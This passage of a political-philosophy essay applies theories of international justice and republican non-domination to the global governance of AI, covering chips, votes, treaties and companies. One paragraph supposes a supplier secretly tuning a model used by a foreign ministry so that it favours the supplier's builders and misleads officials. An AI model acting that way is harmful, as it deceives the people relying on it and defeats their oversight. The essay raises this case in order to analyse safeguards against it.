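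This describes the committee accurately, but Nagel also says that an institution people cannot avoid joining must offer terms that meet a higher standard. He has the state in mind, because its members cannot declare themselves outsiders. If a small country has no realistic alternative to the world trade system, the same reasoning gives its people some claim to better terms. His objection to weaker forms of equality does not defeat this claim, because people can have a right to a hearing without having a right to equal shares. The moderate position is more convincing here than the strong one.

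Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, argues that states coerce outsiders as well as their own members. States use force against outsiders every day when armed guards confront people trying to cross a border without permission, and he says that Blake ignores this. Blake (2001) holds that each form of coercion needs its own justification. A person turned back at the border can demand a reason for her exclusion, but she cannot demand a share of the country's taxes, because its tax law does not bind her. This view keeps full equality within the state but requires states to justify themselves to some foreigners.

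Abizadeh calls Nagel's principle "perverse". If a government owes its people justice because it makes law in their name, a tyrant could apparently escape the duty by ruling through fear alone and never claiming to represent anyone. Nagel can partly answer this with a footnote on colonial rule and military occupation, where he argues that such regimes do owe their subjects justice because they present the law as serving their subjects' interests and expect them to support it as participants. A ruler who claimed nothing of the kind would still be violating human rights, but it remains odd that he would owe his victims less justice than a milder ruler owes his subjects.

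Valentini (2009) accepts the premise that coercion needs justification but rejects the conclusion that demanding duties stop at the border. On her view, what people owe foreigners depends on what kinds of coercion exist between them. In later work she separates coercion by an agent, such as a state that blockades its neighbour, from coercion by a system of rules that no single agent controls, such as international finance. The second kind relies on a broad definition of coercion. Anyone who reserves the word for threats will say that financial rules limit people's options without coercing them, and will need another reason to call those limits unjust.

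### Would an AI authority owe more than safety?

None of these writers discusses an AI authority in the works described here, so the applications that follow are extensions of their arguments.

An authority could take several forms. Under a simple treaty, each government would enforce the limits on its own territory. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would also approve mid-sized training runs in other countries. A stronger arrangement would let a common agency license and fine developers directly and close their data centres.

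Under the simple treaty, a developer who breaks the limits faces her own state, which already owes her a justification for its laws. Under the other two arrangements, foreigners coerce her more directly. But Blake's argument would not entitle her to an equal share of the world's wealth, because licensing large training runs leaves property, work and taxes mostly to national law. The authority would owe her a reason for this particular restriction, such as evidence that the training is dangerous and that the same limit binds everyone.

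It would owe much more if it began to ration, for instance by dividing AI chips among countries under the production cap that the MIRI draft allows. A body that decides how much of a scarce resource each economy receives does internationally part of what property law does within a state. On Blake's reasoning, people who receive little would then deserve an explanation of why others get more chips, though not of why others have higher incomes in general.

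Nagel's condition is stricter, because the authority must also act in the name of those it coerces. A simple treaty between governments does not meet it. American inspectors at a Brazilian university who were there only to protect Americans might not meet it either, since their power would resemble an immigration rule. But the case for the MIRI draft is that superintelligence would endanger everyone. An agency that claimed to protect humanity, and expected developers everywhere to accept its rulings even when they disagreed, would look more like the colonial government in Nagel's footnote, which owes its subjects justice. Nagel would probably still deny that the agency created full duties of socio-economic justice, because it would have one narrow function and depend on states for its power.

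Nagel describes a dilemma for rich countries, which want stronger global institutions for problems such as climate change but not the wider responsibilities that come with them. He expects any authority that can impose its decisions to face pressure to become democratic and to distribute the burdens and benefits of its policies justly. Founders who want few duties therefore have a reason to keep an AI authority weak, by letting each state enforce the rules itself and leave if it chooses. But such an authority may fail to stop the projects it was set up to prevent.

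His own premises may even imply a duty to create a strong authority. He agrees with Hobbes and Immanuel Kant that people have a duty to leave the state of nature and set up a common government to secure their most basic rights. He thinks they can do this more or less locally, without sharing a state with everyone in the world. But if a system built in one country could kill people in all the others, local governments could not secure those rights against it. The duty to create a common authority would then extend to everyone in danger, at least for this one purpose, and demands for justice would follow. The weight of this argument depends on the disputed forecast of catastrophe.

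Sangiovanni would ask what the authority provides and who contributes to it. Protection from a runaway AI system resembles the protection from attack that a state provides, and developers who hold back their projects help to supply it. Suppose, with invented figures, that countries A and B, two of many members, each value this protection at 10 and lose 3 by obeying the training limit. A also gains 5 because nobody may train a rival to the old models that its companies rent out. A ends up with 12 and B with 7, so both do better than they would without the agreement. But A's extra 5 exists only because B and others hold back, so B can reasonably claim part of it as a fair return. B has no similar claim to what A earns from farming or films. A country that could never have trained a large model gives up almost nothing, so it has only a small claim based on reciprocity, however poor it is.

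A shared authority would not turn Brazilians and Americans into one nation, so on Miller's view it would not create duties of equality between them.

### Do chip export controls coerce?

Suppose state A forbids its companies to sell advanced AI chips to buyers in state B. A plainly coerces the companies, which face penalties if they sell. It is less clear whether A coerces B's people. Coercion usually involves threatening to make someone worse off unless she does something. Someone who simply refuses to sell demands nothing, so a shopkeeper who turns a customer away does not coerce her.

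The case changes if A will sell its chips only to countries that sign its AI treaty, because it is then withholding them to influence B's decision. Whether this is a threat depends on what B could otherwise expect. If B has never had the chips, A is offering them in return for a signature. If B's hospitals already run on A's chips, and A will stop supplying parts and updates unless B signs, B stands to lose something it relies on. If A also punishes factories in a third country for selling to B, it is removing B's alternatives as well as withholding its own goods.

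For Nagel, even coercive controls would resemble immigration rules. A does not impose the controls in the name of B's people or ask those people to accept them, so it need only respect their human rights and avoid harming them. It could refuse chips for a weapons laboratory, but would find it harder to defend a cut-off that closed hospitals. Blake holds that each form of coercion needs its own justification. If A coerced B's people, it would therefore owe them a reason, but not equal access to chips. Valentini's broader notion of coercion could also cover a flat refusal to supply chips, provided the controls seriously restrict what B's people can do and A could have chosen otherwise.

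The reason A gives for its export controls has to match what they restrict. Evidence that very large chip clusters can produce dangerous systems supports controls on large orders, but it does not justify stopping a university in B from buying a dozen chips. If A's real aim is to keep its companies ahead, it has given the people in B who lose by the controls no reason they could accept. Export controls can therefore create a duty of justification without any duty of equal distribution.

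### The four decisions

| Decision | Strong form (Nagel) | Moderate form | Rawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions | States may bargain for any limit that respects human rights and does no harm | They also owe a reason to anyone they coerce | Peoples must be able to accept the limit without knowing who leads |
| Checking and enforcement | Inspections by consent; a state that harms others loses its right to be left alone | The same, with a justification for direct coercion | Inspections by consent; force in self-defence or in grave cases of human rights abuse |
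| Benefits | Relief of severe need | Enough for people to live autonomously and for their state to function | Assistance until a society is well-ordered, and correction of unjust effects |
| Membership and votes | States decide; individuals have no direct claim to a vote | A hearing for people whose states cannot realistically leave | Every people is a party to the agreements that bind it |

The hearing in the last row is Cohen and Sabel's proposal. A moderate can accept it and still hold that full equality applies only within the state.

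Moderate statists and Rawls agree most closely about benefits. Both reject a global difference principle and support aid only up to a target, so neither would require a country with advanced AI to share its profits with another that already manages well. Nagel proposes that richer states bargain more humanely, by letting poor countries sell what their low wages allow them to produce cheaply. He calls it indecent, for example, that rich countries subsidise their farmers in ways that keep poor countries' crops out of the market. AI could weaken this remedy. If it takes over call-centre work and translation, access to rich countries' markets will be worth less to countries that sell those services.

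They agree less about restrictions and membership. Blake and Nagel start from individuals, not peoples, and Nagel thinks Rawls is mistaken to require toleration of decent non-liberal peoples. In his view, liberal states have no duty to tolerate non-liberal states or to transform them. Offering cheap computing in return for competitive elections would therefore not violate Nagel's principles, though it goes against Rawls's advice. Such an offer could still be unwise if it drove away a government whose cooperation on safety the donors needed.

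Rawls leaves open how enforcement applies to a peaceful country whose AI project endangers its neighbours. Nagel's condition that a state must not harm others is relevant to this case but does not settle it, because Nagel refers to harm and the neighbours face only a risk of harm.

### Justice by way of injustice

Nagel ends his essay with a speculation that fits poorly with the rest of it. He observes that states usually acquired power before they faced demands to use it fairly. The founders of the United States protected slavery because some of the thirteen former colonies would not have joined otherwise. Abraham Lincoln later fought a civil war to keep the Union together, knowing that progress towards democracy and justice depended on preserving its power. Nagel expects a similar pattern globally, in which powerful states create effective but unjust institutions that serve their own interests,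 and other people gradually force those institutions to become fairer.

The council in the MIRI draft could be such an institution. Its two founding powers might accept it because it favours them, and it can later admit others. Nagel presents his forecast as independent of the dispute with cosmopolitans, so someone who thinks everyone has an equal claim to AI's benefits could also support the council as a first step. The alternative may be no agreement, which would leave weaker countries facing the same dangers with even less influence.

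But they cannot rely on the forecast. Many of the enslaved people whose bondage helped hold the American union together died before slavery ended, and many unjust regimes have lasted for centuries or collapsed without reform. Reformers have also usually had some means of pressure, such as refusing to work, pay taxes or fight. A council that controlled the most capable AI systems might depend much less on the cooperation of the people it governed, leaving them few ways to press for better terms.

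## Domination between states and the authority to make rules

The republican tradition of thought about freedom began in ancient Rome and has nothing to do with any modern party. Republicans hold that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them, whether or not anyone uses it. They call subjection to such power domination, and its absence non-domination. They would say that a council nobody could put pressure on wronged the rest of the world even if it governed well, for example by setting a sensible limit on AI training, sharing the benefits generously and treating every country with courtesy.

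Their usual example is a slave with a kind master. In *What Is Republicanism?* (Groupe d'études géopolitiques, 2024), the philosopher Philip Pettit explains that the Romans considered such a slave unfree even if the master never interfered with him. A citizen was free because the law protected him in the choices central to a human life.

Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, defines domination as being subject to someone's power to interfere intentionally in one's choices without one's permission or control. Interference can mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving people about their options. The power is greatest when its holders could interfere without resistance or loss to themselves. Domination therefore comes in degrees, and anything that gives the holders something to lose by interfering reduces it.

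Pettit argues, against those who care only about actual interference, that a slave loses something even if his master will almost certainly leave him alone. The slave can't pursue his own wishes without watching whether they will put him out of favour. That is a real loss, but counting punishments wouldn't measure it, because a master has no need to punish a slave who constantly flatters him.

The idea of domination needs a limit when applied to relations between states. A large country could invade almost any small neighbour, and if that possibility alone were an injustice, only equal armies would remove it. Pettit proposes a less demanding standard, on which countries have enough protection when their representatives can speak plainly to one another, without anyone having to beg or being allowed to give orders.

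### Free peoples

For Pettit, a people is the citizens of a state, and it must be free at home as well as abroad. A benevolent colonial government might protect its subjects from one another well and still dominate them, because nothing would oblige it to continue. Citizens are free if they impose the terms on which the state acts. When the state builds a prison in someone's neighbourhood, she should be able to see this as tough luck and have no reason to suspect a hostile or biased will behind it.

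Pettit thinks foreign control of a state matters because of its effect on the citizens, not because dominating an organisation is bad in itself. If another country can stop their parliament from passing certain laws, citizens do not fully control their own government, however fair their elections are.

Pettit limits a free people's "sovereign liberties" to choices that all peoples can exercise at once. This excludes interfering with other peoples, exhausting shared fish stocks, and adding unilaterally to harms such as climate change or antibiotic-resistant bacteria. He also wants limits on what a state may license others to do. If these limits, which Rawls's eight principles lack, were extended to AI, even a peaceful country would have no right to build a system likely to escape control. But Pettit expects peoples to settle the list of liberties through long debate and compromise, which is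 slow for a technology that changes every year.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Pettit's ideal order protects states that are effective and represent their people. *The Domination of States* objects that other states need protection too. Whoever dominates a dictatorship also dominates its people, who lose some of their power to give themselves a better constitution. Suppose a foreign government controls the AI that a dictator's ministries run on, and uses that control to make him release political prisoners. The prisoners are better off, but the foreign government keeps its power over the country and may later use it for a worse purpose.

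None of this requires states to be equally wealthy. Smith (2019), in *A normative foundation for statism*, uses the ideal of non-domination to argue that economic equality is a duty only within states, because a state has direct authority over its citizens. Smith adds that the global order should prevent domination between states and help them achieve equality at home.

### Protection through states or around them

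Pettit worries mainly about powerful states and regards international agencies as less threatening. Cécile Laborde disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she is concerned with "systemic" domination, in which powerful states entrench their position through unfair structures in areas such as trade. A country can then be at a disadvantage even when nobody is threatening it. Laborde and Ronzoni argue in *What is a Free State?* that globalisation has created unchecked forms of power that give other states and non-state actors new ways to dominate a state.

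All three are internationalists in the sense used in *Free states for free citizens!?*. They want international institutions to protect free states while remaining under states' control. Republican cosmopolitans, such as James Bohman and José Luis Martí, want some decisions to move beyond states, even to a world federation. Bohman argues that democracies can also dominate, because their citizens make decisions that bind outsiders, who have no vote. He compares such countries to gated communities.

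Voters in country A may choose the rules for an AI model that millions of people use in country B. An internationalist would strengthen B's government so that it could regulate the model or bargain over it. A cosmopolitan would let users in B complain to a global body. If B's government is using the model to find and silence its critics, strengthening that government makes things worse for them. But a global body controlled by A's diplomats would be little use to B. People probably need both kinds of protection, because either their own government or a foreign supplier could threaten them.

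### Equal power, and who would create it

Ypi (2008), in *Statist Cosmopolitanism*, goes further than Pettit and wants states to have equal power. She begins with the claim, accepted by most people in the debate, that everyone should have enough for a minimally decent life. In her view, securing this for individuals also requires attention to how power is distributed among states. She treats power as a positional good, whose value depends on how much others have. A government that acquires last year's AI models may be no stronger in negotiations if its rivals have this year's.

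Ypi holds cosmopolitan principles, but she thinks only states can make global equality feasible and stable. A "cosmopolitan avant-garde" of activists within each country would persuade citizens to see global justice as part of their state's purpose. The campaigns to abolish slavery and win votes for women are precedents.

Ulaş, in *Transforming (but not Transcending) the State System?*, shares her cosmopolitan principles but doubts that the activists would succeed. He cites Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's finding that transnational campaigns do best against legal inequality or clear physical harm with a short chain of causes. Activists persuaded people that the World Bank was responsible for damage from projects it funded, but found it harder to connect the International Monetary Fund with food riots. By this measure, a campaign for badly paid data labellers has better prospects than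 one about the unequal distribution of the world's computing power, whose causes are long and disputed. Ulaş adds that daily life in a state, with its taxes, schools and news, keeps reminding people whom they belong with.

In his other criticism, Ulaş assumes that the activists succeed and every state wants global equality. Some states would still have better land, bigger markets or luckier harvests, and no government could foresee how its economic decisions would combine with everyone else's. Inequality would return, and the richer states would correct it with regular transfers. Ulaş objects that the transfers would leave the power gap in place, and that nothing the powerful states did voluntarily could close it. He concludes that states with cosmopolitan aims would join a federal world state, which could leave languages, schools and local matters to its members.

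Ulaş's point about transfers fits AI well, since a country that gives others free access to its models can also withdraw it. But he overstates the point, because the federation he proposes could also begin only if powerful states agreed to join. It matters more whether those states can later take back, on their own, what they gave up. If A rents B a model, A keeps the power. Selling B chips shifts a little of that power to B, as does giving B a vote it can use against A.

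### AI that a country cannot replace or inspect

In the earlier fishing example, B gave up fishing waters because its hospitals and tax offices could not operate without A's AI. Rawls would see an injustice once that dependence distorted the negotiations. If we extend Pettit's test to AI, B has a complaint even before negotiations begin, provided A could cut off the service without much harm to itself. B still has that complaint even though A has supplied the service reliably for a decade.

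Being unable to inspect the AI is a separate problem. Suppose B's ministry of transport uses a foreign model to compare bids for a new port. If the supplier adjusted the model to favour its own country's builders, officials in B would see a slightly different ranking, with plausible reasons for it. They would still make the decision, but they would be misled about the options, which Pettit counts as interference. Having a second supplier would not protect B if its officials never learned that they had reason to switch.

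B could reduce these powers without building frontier AI of its own.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A second supplier | Cut-offs and high prices | Both suppliers answer to the same government |
| Long notice of withdrawal, enforced by a court that neither side controls | Sudden cut-offs | The supplier can ignore the court at no cost |
| A stored copy of the model that B may run if service stops | Cut-offs | B has no chips to run it, or the model is too dangerous to copy |
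| A right to test the model and see every update | Hidden manipulation | B has nobody able to do the testing |
| Joint purchasing with other dependent countries | Weak bargaining power | The supplier tempts members away with private deals |

The table leaves out promises of good behaviour because the supplier could break them, so they protect B no better than a master's kindness protects a slave.

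How much protection B needs depends partly on how long it would take to replace the system. If replacement takes 18 months, six months' notice alone would leave B's hospitals without the system for a year. A stored copy that stays usable for another 12 months would cover that gap, so B's negotiators could say no without cutting off the hospitals. B would also need the right to test the model, since notice and copies don't protect against a model that misleads its users.

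B would still depend on A to some extent. A could refuse to sell B newer models, and old software becomes easier to attack, so B's contract should include security updates. But this would be much like most countries' dependence on foreign aircraft, because B would have time and alternatives if relations worsened. If A also relies on B for something, such as chipmaking machines, each has a way to resist the other.

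### Rules that two powers make for everyone

Pettit distinguishes constraints that a state endorses by joining a treaty from constraints that others impose on it. Later amendments by the American and Chinese council in the MIRI draft would mostly be imposed.

His idea of tough luck shows what would make such authority more acceptable. Suppose a lower ceiling on AI training ends a project at a Brazilian university. Brazilians could regard this as bad luck if every member had agreed to the formula that lowered the ceiling, for instance one tied to measured progress in training methods, and if the new ceiling also stopped projects in California. If two governments had chosen the figure in private, Brazilians could not regard the result as bad luck, even if the figure were the same, because they could not tell whether those governments had chosen it to protect their own companies.

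If Brazil refused the agreement, it would still be dominated, because whoever built the most capable systems would have power over it and no treaty would restrain them. A republican might therefore accept rule by the two powers for a limited time. For example, the council's power to amend the treaty could lapse after five years unless most of the other members voted to renew it. Nagel expects outsiders to make unjust institutions fairer over time, and an expiry date would give them a way to do so. It would work only if the council could not keep this power by force after losing the vote.

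### Judging institutions together

Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, propose judging global rules for AI by both the procedure that produces them and their results, using standards such as democracy and justice. They report that international organisations launched 166 AI initiatives between 2015 and 2021 and national authorities launched 154, but that no central institution makes the rules.

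Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, who belong to that group, argue in separate work that one cannot assess fairness and democracy by looking at each body separately. They set three conditions for any adequate account. It must consider democratic values, the political bodies involved and how they make decisions together. It must consider how AI's benefits and burdens fall on people, as well as how AI systems treat individuals. And it must cover a range of basic institutions, because rules about the technology alone will not produce justice. For example, an AI council might have a fair voting system while a trade body sets the patent rules that decide who can make chips, and lenders decide which countries can afford them.

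These are conditions for a theory, so they do not specify who should get votes or how many. In later work on political legitimacy, Erman and Furendal argue that good results are not enough and that rule-making must also meet a democratic minimum. They conclude that much of the global AI governance of the early 2020s lacked properties it needed to be legitimate.

### Counting votes

A world AI body could give each state one vote, weight votes by population, or weight them by capability. This table applies the three methods to the 193 members of the United Nations, using rounded population figures and the Paris Peace Forum's 2025 estimate of who controls the world's AI computing power.

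| Share of votes | One per state | By population | By computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 4% | 75% |
| China | 0.5% | 17% | 15% |
| European Union members | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| Everyone else | 85% | 73% | 5% |

If votes followed computing power, the United States could pass anything on its own, even under a two-thirds rule. The case for weighting votes by capability is that limits on AI achieve nothing unless the countries able to break them agree. That is a good reason to give those countries a veto over limits, but not to let them impose duties on everyone else. The International Monetary Fund similarly weights votes mostly by financial contributions. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, enough to block the major decisions that require 85 per cent.

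With one vote per state, countries that give up almost nothing could set the ceiling for the few that give up a great deal. A citizen of Tuvalu would also have far more voting weight than a citizen of India. Voting by population corrects this imbalance between citizens but gives China and India together over a third of the votes. Population voting also treats people as equals only if the governments casting the votes answer to them, which many do not.

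The fund that helps poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, avoids choosing a single measure. Its executive committee has 14 seats, seven for developing countries and seven for the others, which pay for the fund. The members try to agree by consensus. If they fail, a decision needs two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of each group. If all 14 vote, that means at least ten votes, with at least four from each group, so the seven paying countries could not pass a decision with the support of only three developing countries.

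The arrangement leaves each side dependent on the other, which fits the republican test. An AI agreement could copy it, but someone would have to decide which countries belong in each group. If only the United States and China counted as AI powers, a majority of their group would require both, so each would have a veto. Including ten or twelve countries with significant computing power would remove the veto, but the other members could then outvote the two governments whose compliance matters most. Double majorities are also slow, so a committee might let inspectors suspend a dangerous training run immediately and require both majorities to keep it suspended for more than a month.

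### Whether the world needs one government

Ulaş wants a federation with the power to enforce its laws, partly because votes settle little if the losers can ignore the result. Torbjörn Tännsjö, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, wants a world state partly for the same reason. Rawls takes his objection to a world state from Kant, who thought that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so that a "soulless despotism" would eventually collapse into anarchy. But Kant directed this warning at a universal monarchy and considered a world republic of free and equal individuals the ideal end of history, so Rawls adopts only part of his view.

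The political theorist Michael Walzer adds that some cultures and religions survive only if they can keep some distance from others, which a global state might not allow.

The usual reply is that there are alternatives to sovereign states other than a single central government. Rawls objects to a unified regime with the normal powers of a central government. Debra Satz calls the choice between such a regime and today's states a false dilemma. Pogge would divide final authority by subject, with a global body deciding some matters and states the rest. An agency with final authority over only the largest AI training runs would fit Pogge's scheme and avoid much of what Rawls feared.

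Tännsjö thinks sovereignty cannot be divided in this way, because somebody has to decide which level handles a disputed question. The agency might say, for example, that it cannot limit AI training without also vetting mathematics papers. If it may define its own powers, they can grow without limit, but if each state may define them, a state can escape any ruling it dislikes. Federations usually leave such disputes to a court. A court with judges from many countries could settle them for AI, but it could not compel a great power to obey. Tännsjö's argument therefore shows that divided authority depends on powerful states accepting some rulings against them, but not that it is impossible, since countries sometimes comply with rulings that nobody could force on them.

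Alexander Wendt predicts that a world state will form regardless of what philosophers recommend. He argues that as destructive technology spreads to smaller states and groups, great powers will no longer be able to protect themselves and will need enforceable common rules. He bases this on nuclear weapons and terrorism. AI fits the pattern if models that anyone can download spread dangerous abilities widely. If AI instead gives a few countries a lasting lead, they will need common rules less, and his reason for expecting a world state will be weaker.

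With advanced AI, a global despotism might also last much longer than Kant expected. An emperor in Kant's day could not watch distant provinces, but a government with advanced AI might monitor everyone cheaply and need far fewer loyal officials. This possibility counts strongly against any plan that gives one body both the power to enforce the rules and sole possession of the most capable systems.

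### Companies without a seat

Governments would sign an AI agreement, cast the votes and appoint the inspectors, but companies do most of the leading AI work. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on international law, notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI index tracked. The essay suggests that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power rather than between East and West or North and South.

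The main theories of international justice do not easily accommodate such companies. Rawls's parties represent peoples, those in a global original position represent individuals, and state-centred writers ask what a state owes its citizens. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give companies duties to share AI's benefits, but a company can share those benefits generously and still make all the decisions itself. Pettit comes closest to including these companies, because he counts multinational corporations among the bodies that can dominate a people. In his example, a company lets a government understand that it will move its jobs abroad unless the government cuts corporation tax. An AI company could do the same by hinting that it might withdraw a service that hospitals rely on.

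*Silicon Sovereigns* compares today's technology companies with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. The essay accepts that today's companies lack such economic and military power, but suggests that they have more cultural and political influence. When the British state took over the East India Company's rule in India in 1858, Indians still had no control over the power that ruled them. Similarly, if a government nationalised its leading AI company today, its own citizens might gain some control over the technology, but people abroad would still have none, and would be subject to a foreign state with an army instead of a company.

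Pettit's limit on what states may license suggests that host countries should answer for their companies. Other countries would then have a government to hold responsible, and an AI treaty could require hosts to enforce its limits on every developer in their territory. But Tallberg and colleagues point out that these companies operate in many jurisdictions, so one country's rules will not be enough. A host may also depend on the company. If its army and tax office run on a model that only the company understands, the government is in much the same position as country B and needs the same safeguards before it can regulate any developer.

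International rules could also place duties directly on companies. The political theorist Iris Marion Young, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposed global regulatory bodies whose rules would bind corporations and individuals as well as states. A body of this kind for AI might require developers to admit inspectors, report accidents and give notice before ending an essential service. Some developers may do these things without a rule, but a company that admits inspectors voluntarily can later refuse them.

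*Silicon Sovereigns* draws on Waqar Zaidi's history of British and American proposals, made between 1920 and 1950, to move aviation and atomic energy from national to international control. Some included an international air force to keep the peace. The plans failed and left only modest oversight of civil aviation and atomic energy. Many of the proposed world forces would have been particular countries' armed services, often the proposer's own, under an international flag. Countries proposing international control of AI would also be tempted to present their own control as international.

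If companies have duties under an agreement, they will probably ask for a say in it. One precedent is the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency to whose annual conference each member country sends four voting delegates: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. An AI body could similarly balance delegates for developers with delegates for the people who label their data or use their systems. Regulators have good reason to consult developers, who know things that regulators need to know. That knowledge is a weak reason to give developers votes, however, because a company that can withhold it already has more influence than any delegate for the data labellers could have.

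## Whether unlike states could agree and keep the agreement

An AI agreement that divides votes well still achieves little unless the states that could do the most damage join it and stay. One question is whether peoples behind a veil of ignorance would accept the terms. A second is whether actual governments, which know what they would give up, would sign. A third is whether governments that signed would cheat or leave once they were strong enough to do better alone. North Korea, for example, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

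Rawls can be fairly confident that peoples would agree, because he defines them as willing to offer fair terms and keep them. The harder cases are governments that do not fit the definition.

### Truces and settlements

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls describes a modus vivendi as a treaty between two states with opposed aims. They settle on terms that neither can gain by breaking, but each would pursue its aims at the other's expense if circumstances changed. His example is Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so they tolerated each other only where neither could win. Such a truce may last for generations, but Rawls's test is whether the parties would still keep its terms if one of them became stronger.

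Rawls contrasts this with stability for the right reasons, in which people keep to fair terms because they have come to accept them as fair, usually by living under institutions that follow them. He expects peoples to learn in a similar way. If they honour the Law of Peoples for some time, and each can see that the others intend to comply, they begin to trust one another.

Rawls's main evidence is that established democracies have hardly ever fought one another. Political scientists disagree about the explanation, and the record covers only democracies, so it is weak evidence about a pact between the United States and China.

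A truce can also become an agreement that both sides support for its own sake. Rawls thinks that citizens who first accept a constitution reluctantly may find that it works and become attached to it. Similarly, two governments might admit each other's AI inspectors for selfish reasons, and twenty years later each might have an agency full of officials who believe in the system. But the balance of power in AI could change long before anyone became attached to the rules.

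Rawls thinks allegiance to the Law of Peoples depends on affinity, a sense of closeness that is naturally weaker between distant cultures but can grow as peoples work together in common institutions. Brown (2010) argues in *On the Public Reason of the Society of Peoples* that affinity will not develop without this cooperation, which is itself unlikely to begin without affinity. Brown's partial solution concerns how leaders argue with one another.

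### Reasons that other peoples could accept

Rawls holds that officials in a democracy who defend a basic law owe citizens reasons that people of different faiths and philosophies could accept. He calls such reasons public reason, and the duty to offer them the duty of civility. He thinks peoples owe one another something similar. In a passage that Brown quotes, he says that tolerating a non-liberal people means both refraining from punishing it and recognising it as an equal member in good standing, with a duty to give others public reasons for its actions.

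This duty would rule out some familiar arguments about AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This argument may persuade Americans, but it gives China no reason to limit its own training. Either government could, however, propose to the other a rule that every developer must test a powerful model before releasing it.

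Brown thinks leaders should also be free to use reasons that only some people share, as long as they offer public reasons in due course. As a presidential candidate, Barack Obama gave both religious and secular reasons for acting on climate change, to audiences at home and abroad. A leader could likewise tell believers that God made human beings responsible for decisions about life and death, and tell other governments that uncontrolled weapons endanger everyone. Brown hopes this will reach people who distrust the language of liberal diplomats.

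Brown concedes that leaders may use such reasons as a disguise. He imagines an industrialised country arguing that Confucianism requires China's exemption from limits on emissions, when its real aim is to improve its trade with China. A government could similarly cite its people's need for new medicines to exempt its largest AI company. Brown replies that elected leaders would drop arguments that kept failing, and that they should give only the public reason when another reason would undermine it.

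Public reason also requires some agreement about facts. Brown says a leader who claims that severe climate change is almost impossible is not offering a public reason, because the claim contradicts the probabilities that the world's scientists accept. Scientists have no accepted probability for a catastrophe caused by AI, so this test could not exclude a very low estimate or a high one.

Brown makes two other changes to Rawls's account that suit AI governance. He extends the duty of civility to some non-state bodies, including multinational corporations, so a developer lobbying against a training limit would have a duty to give reasons that people in other countries could accept. He also lets leaders appeal to reasonable conceptions of international justice other than Rawls's. A delegate could then object that a treaty neglects the world's poorest people, even though none of the eight principles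 mentions them.

None of this makes anyone comply. A government with no interest in justifying itself can ignore the duty, or give good reasons and then break its word. The reasons are still somewhat useful, because critics can quote them against the government.

### Whether the AI powers are peoples

Rawls's account of public reason is meant for the Society of Peoples, and it is unclear how many of the leading AI powers belong to it. Rawls doesn't list its present-day members. Buchanan holds that the populations of states are not peoples in Rawls's sense, so on his view no AI power would qualify. The classifications below follow Rawls's criteria, but someone who weighed the evidence differently could dispute each of them.

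The United States has the best claim to count as a liberal people, as a constitutional democracy with contested elections. But in *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls criticises it for helping to overthrow the governments of weaker democracies, including those of Salvador Allende in Chile, Jacobo Árbenz in Guatemala and Mohammad Mossadegh in Iran. He blames economic interests acting without the public's knowledge, and treats these cases as the failings of an imperfect democracy. He also requires that a liberal people's government not take direction from concentrated private interests, so the influence of large AI companies in Washington could count against the United States too.

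China consults some groups outside the Communist Party through its People's Political Consultative Conference, which includes representatives of religions, ethnic minorities and smaller parties. This slightly resembles Rawls's consultation hierarchy, but he requires that people be free to dissent and that officials answer them seriously. The human rights criterion is a greater obstacle to counting China as a decent people. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office found that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejects the finding, but if the finding is correct, China is not a decent people, despite the constitutional promises that Chen cites.

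Russia fails more clearly, because it invaded Ukraine in 2022. That March, 141 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution that deplored the invasion as aggression.

A low democracy rating does not show whether a country is a decent people, in Rawls's sense, or an oppressive state. In *Freedom in the World 2025*, the American organisation Freedom House scored the United States 84 out of 100, Russia 12 and China 9. The scores measure political rights and civil liberties, and Kazanistan, Rawls's imaginary example of a decent people, would also score badly because it reserves its highest offices for Muslims.

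Suppose China is not well-ordered in Rawls's sense and no AI agreement can work without it. In the 1993 essay, Rawls says that law-abiding societies can at best establish a modus vivendi with outlaw regimes that seek to expand, and that they have duties to the people living under such a regime but not to its rulers. His theory therefore permits a treaty with China, but not one with the kind of stability he most wanted. The fairness of the terms would also be in doubt, because the second original position represents only well-ordered peoples. Negotiators could still ask whether they would accept the same terms if their own country were behind in AI, and whether the treaty protects ordinary people in China as well as it protects their government.

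A practical objection to basing a treaty on this test is that the United States would be judging its main rival, and China could reply with the list of governments the United States has overthrown.

### Does Rawls tolerate too much?

Some liberals think that Rawls already admits too many governments. Tan makes this argument in *Toleration, Diversity, and Global Justice* (2000). A liberal state tolerates different religions and philosophies, but not political arrangements that deny people their basic liberties. A church may teach that women should obey their husbands, because the law lets its members vote, divorce and leave. The subjects of a decent hierarchical government have no higher authority to protect them, and emigrating is far harder than leaving a church. Tan concludes that liberals who tolerate such a government abandon those of its subjects who share liberal beliefs. He argues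 that liberal governments can criticise a regime and support its reformers without using force.

Pogge objects that Rawls changes liberal principles to suit governments that reject them. In his view, liberals should instead argue for global rules they believe to be just.

Rawls answers that decent societies can reform in their own way, and that refusing to respect a people wounds them and breeds resentment. He could also point to his imagined country of Kazanistan, where dissent led to reform. This is a good argument for patience with a government that listens to its critics, but not with one that locks them up.

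The stronger reply for AI is based on safety rather than respect. An agreement without the United States would leave most of the world's AI computing power outside the rules. China's share is much smaller but still far more than a single dangerous project would need. Excluding a government because it persecutes its citizens would free it from the training limit without helping those citizens.

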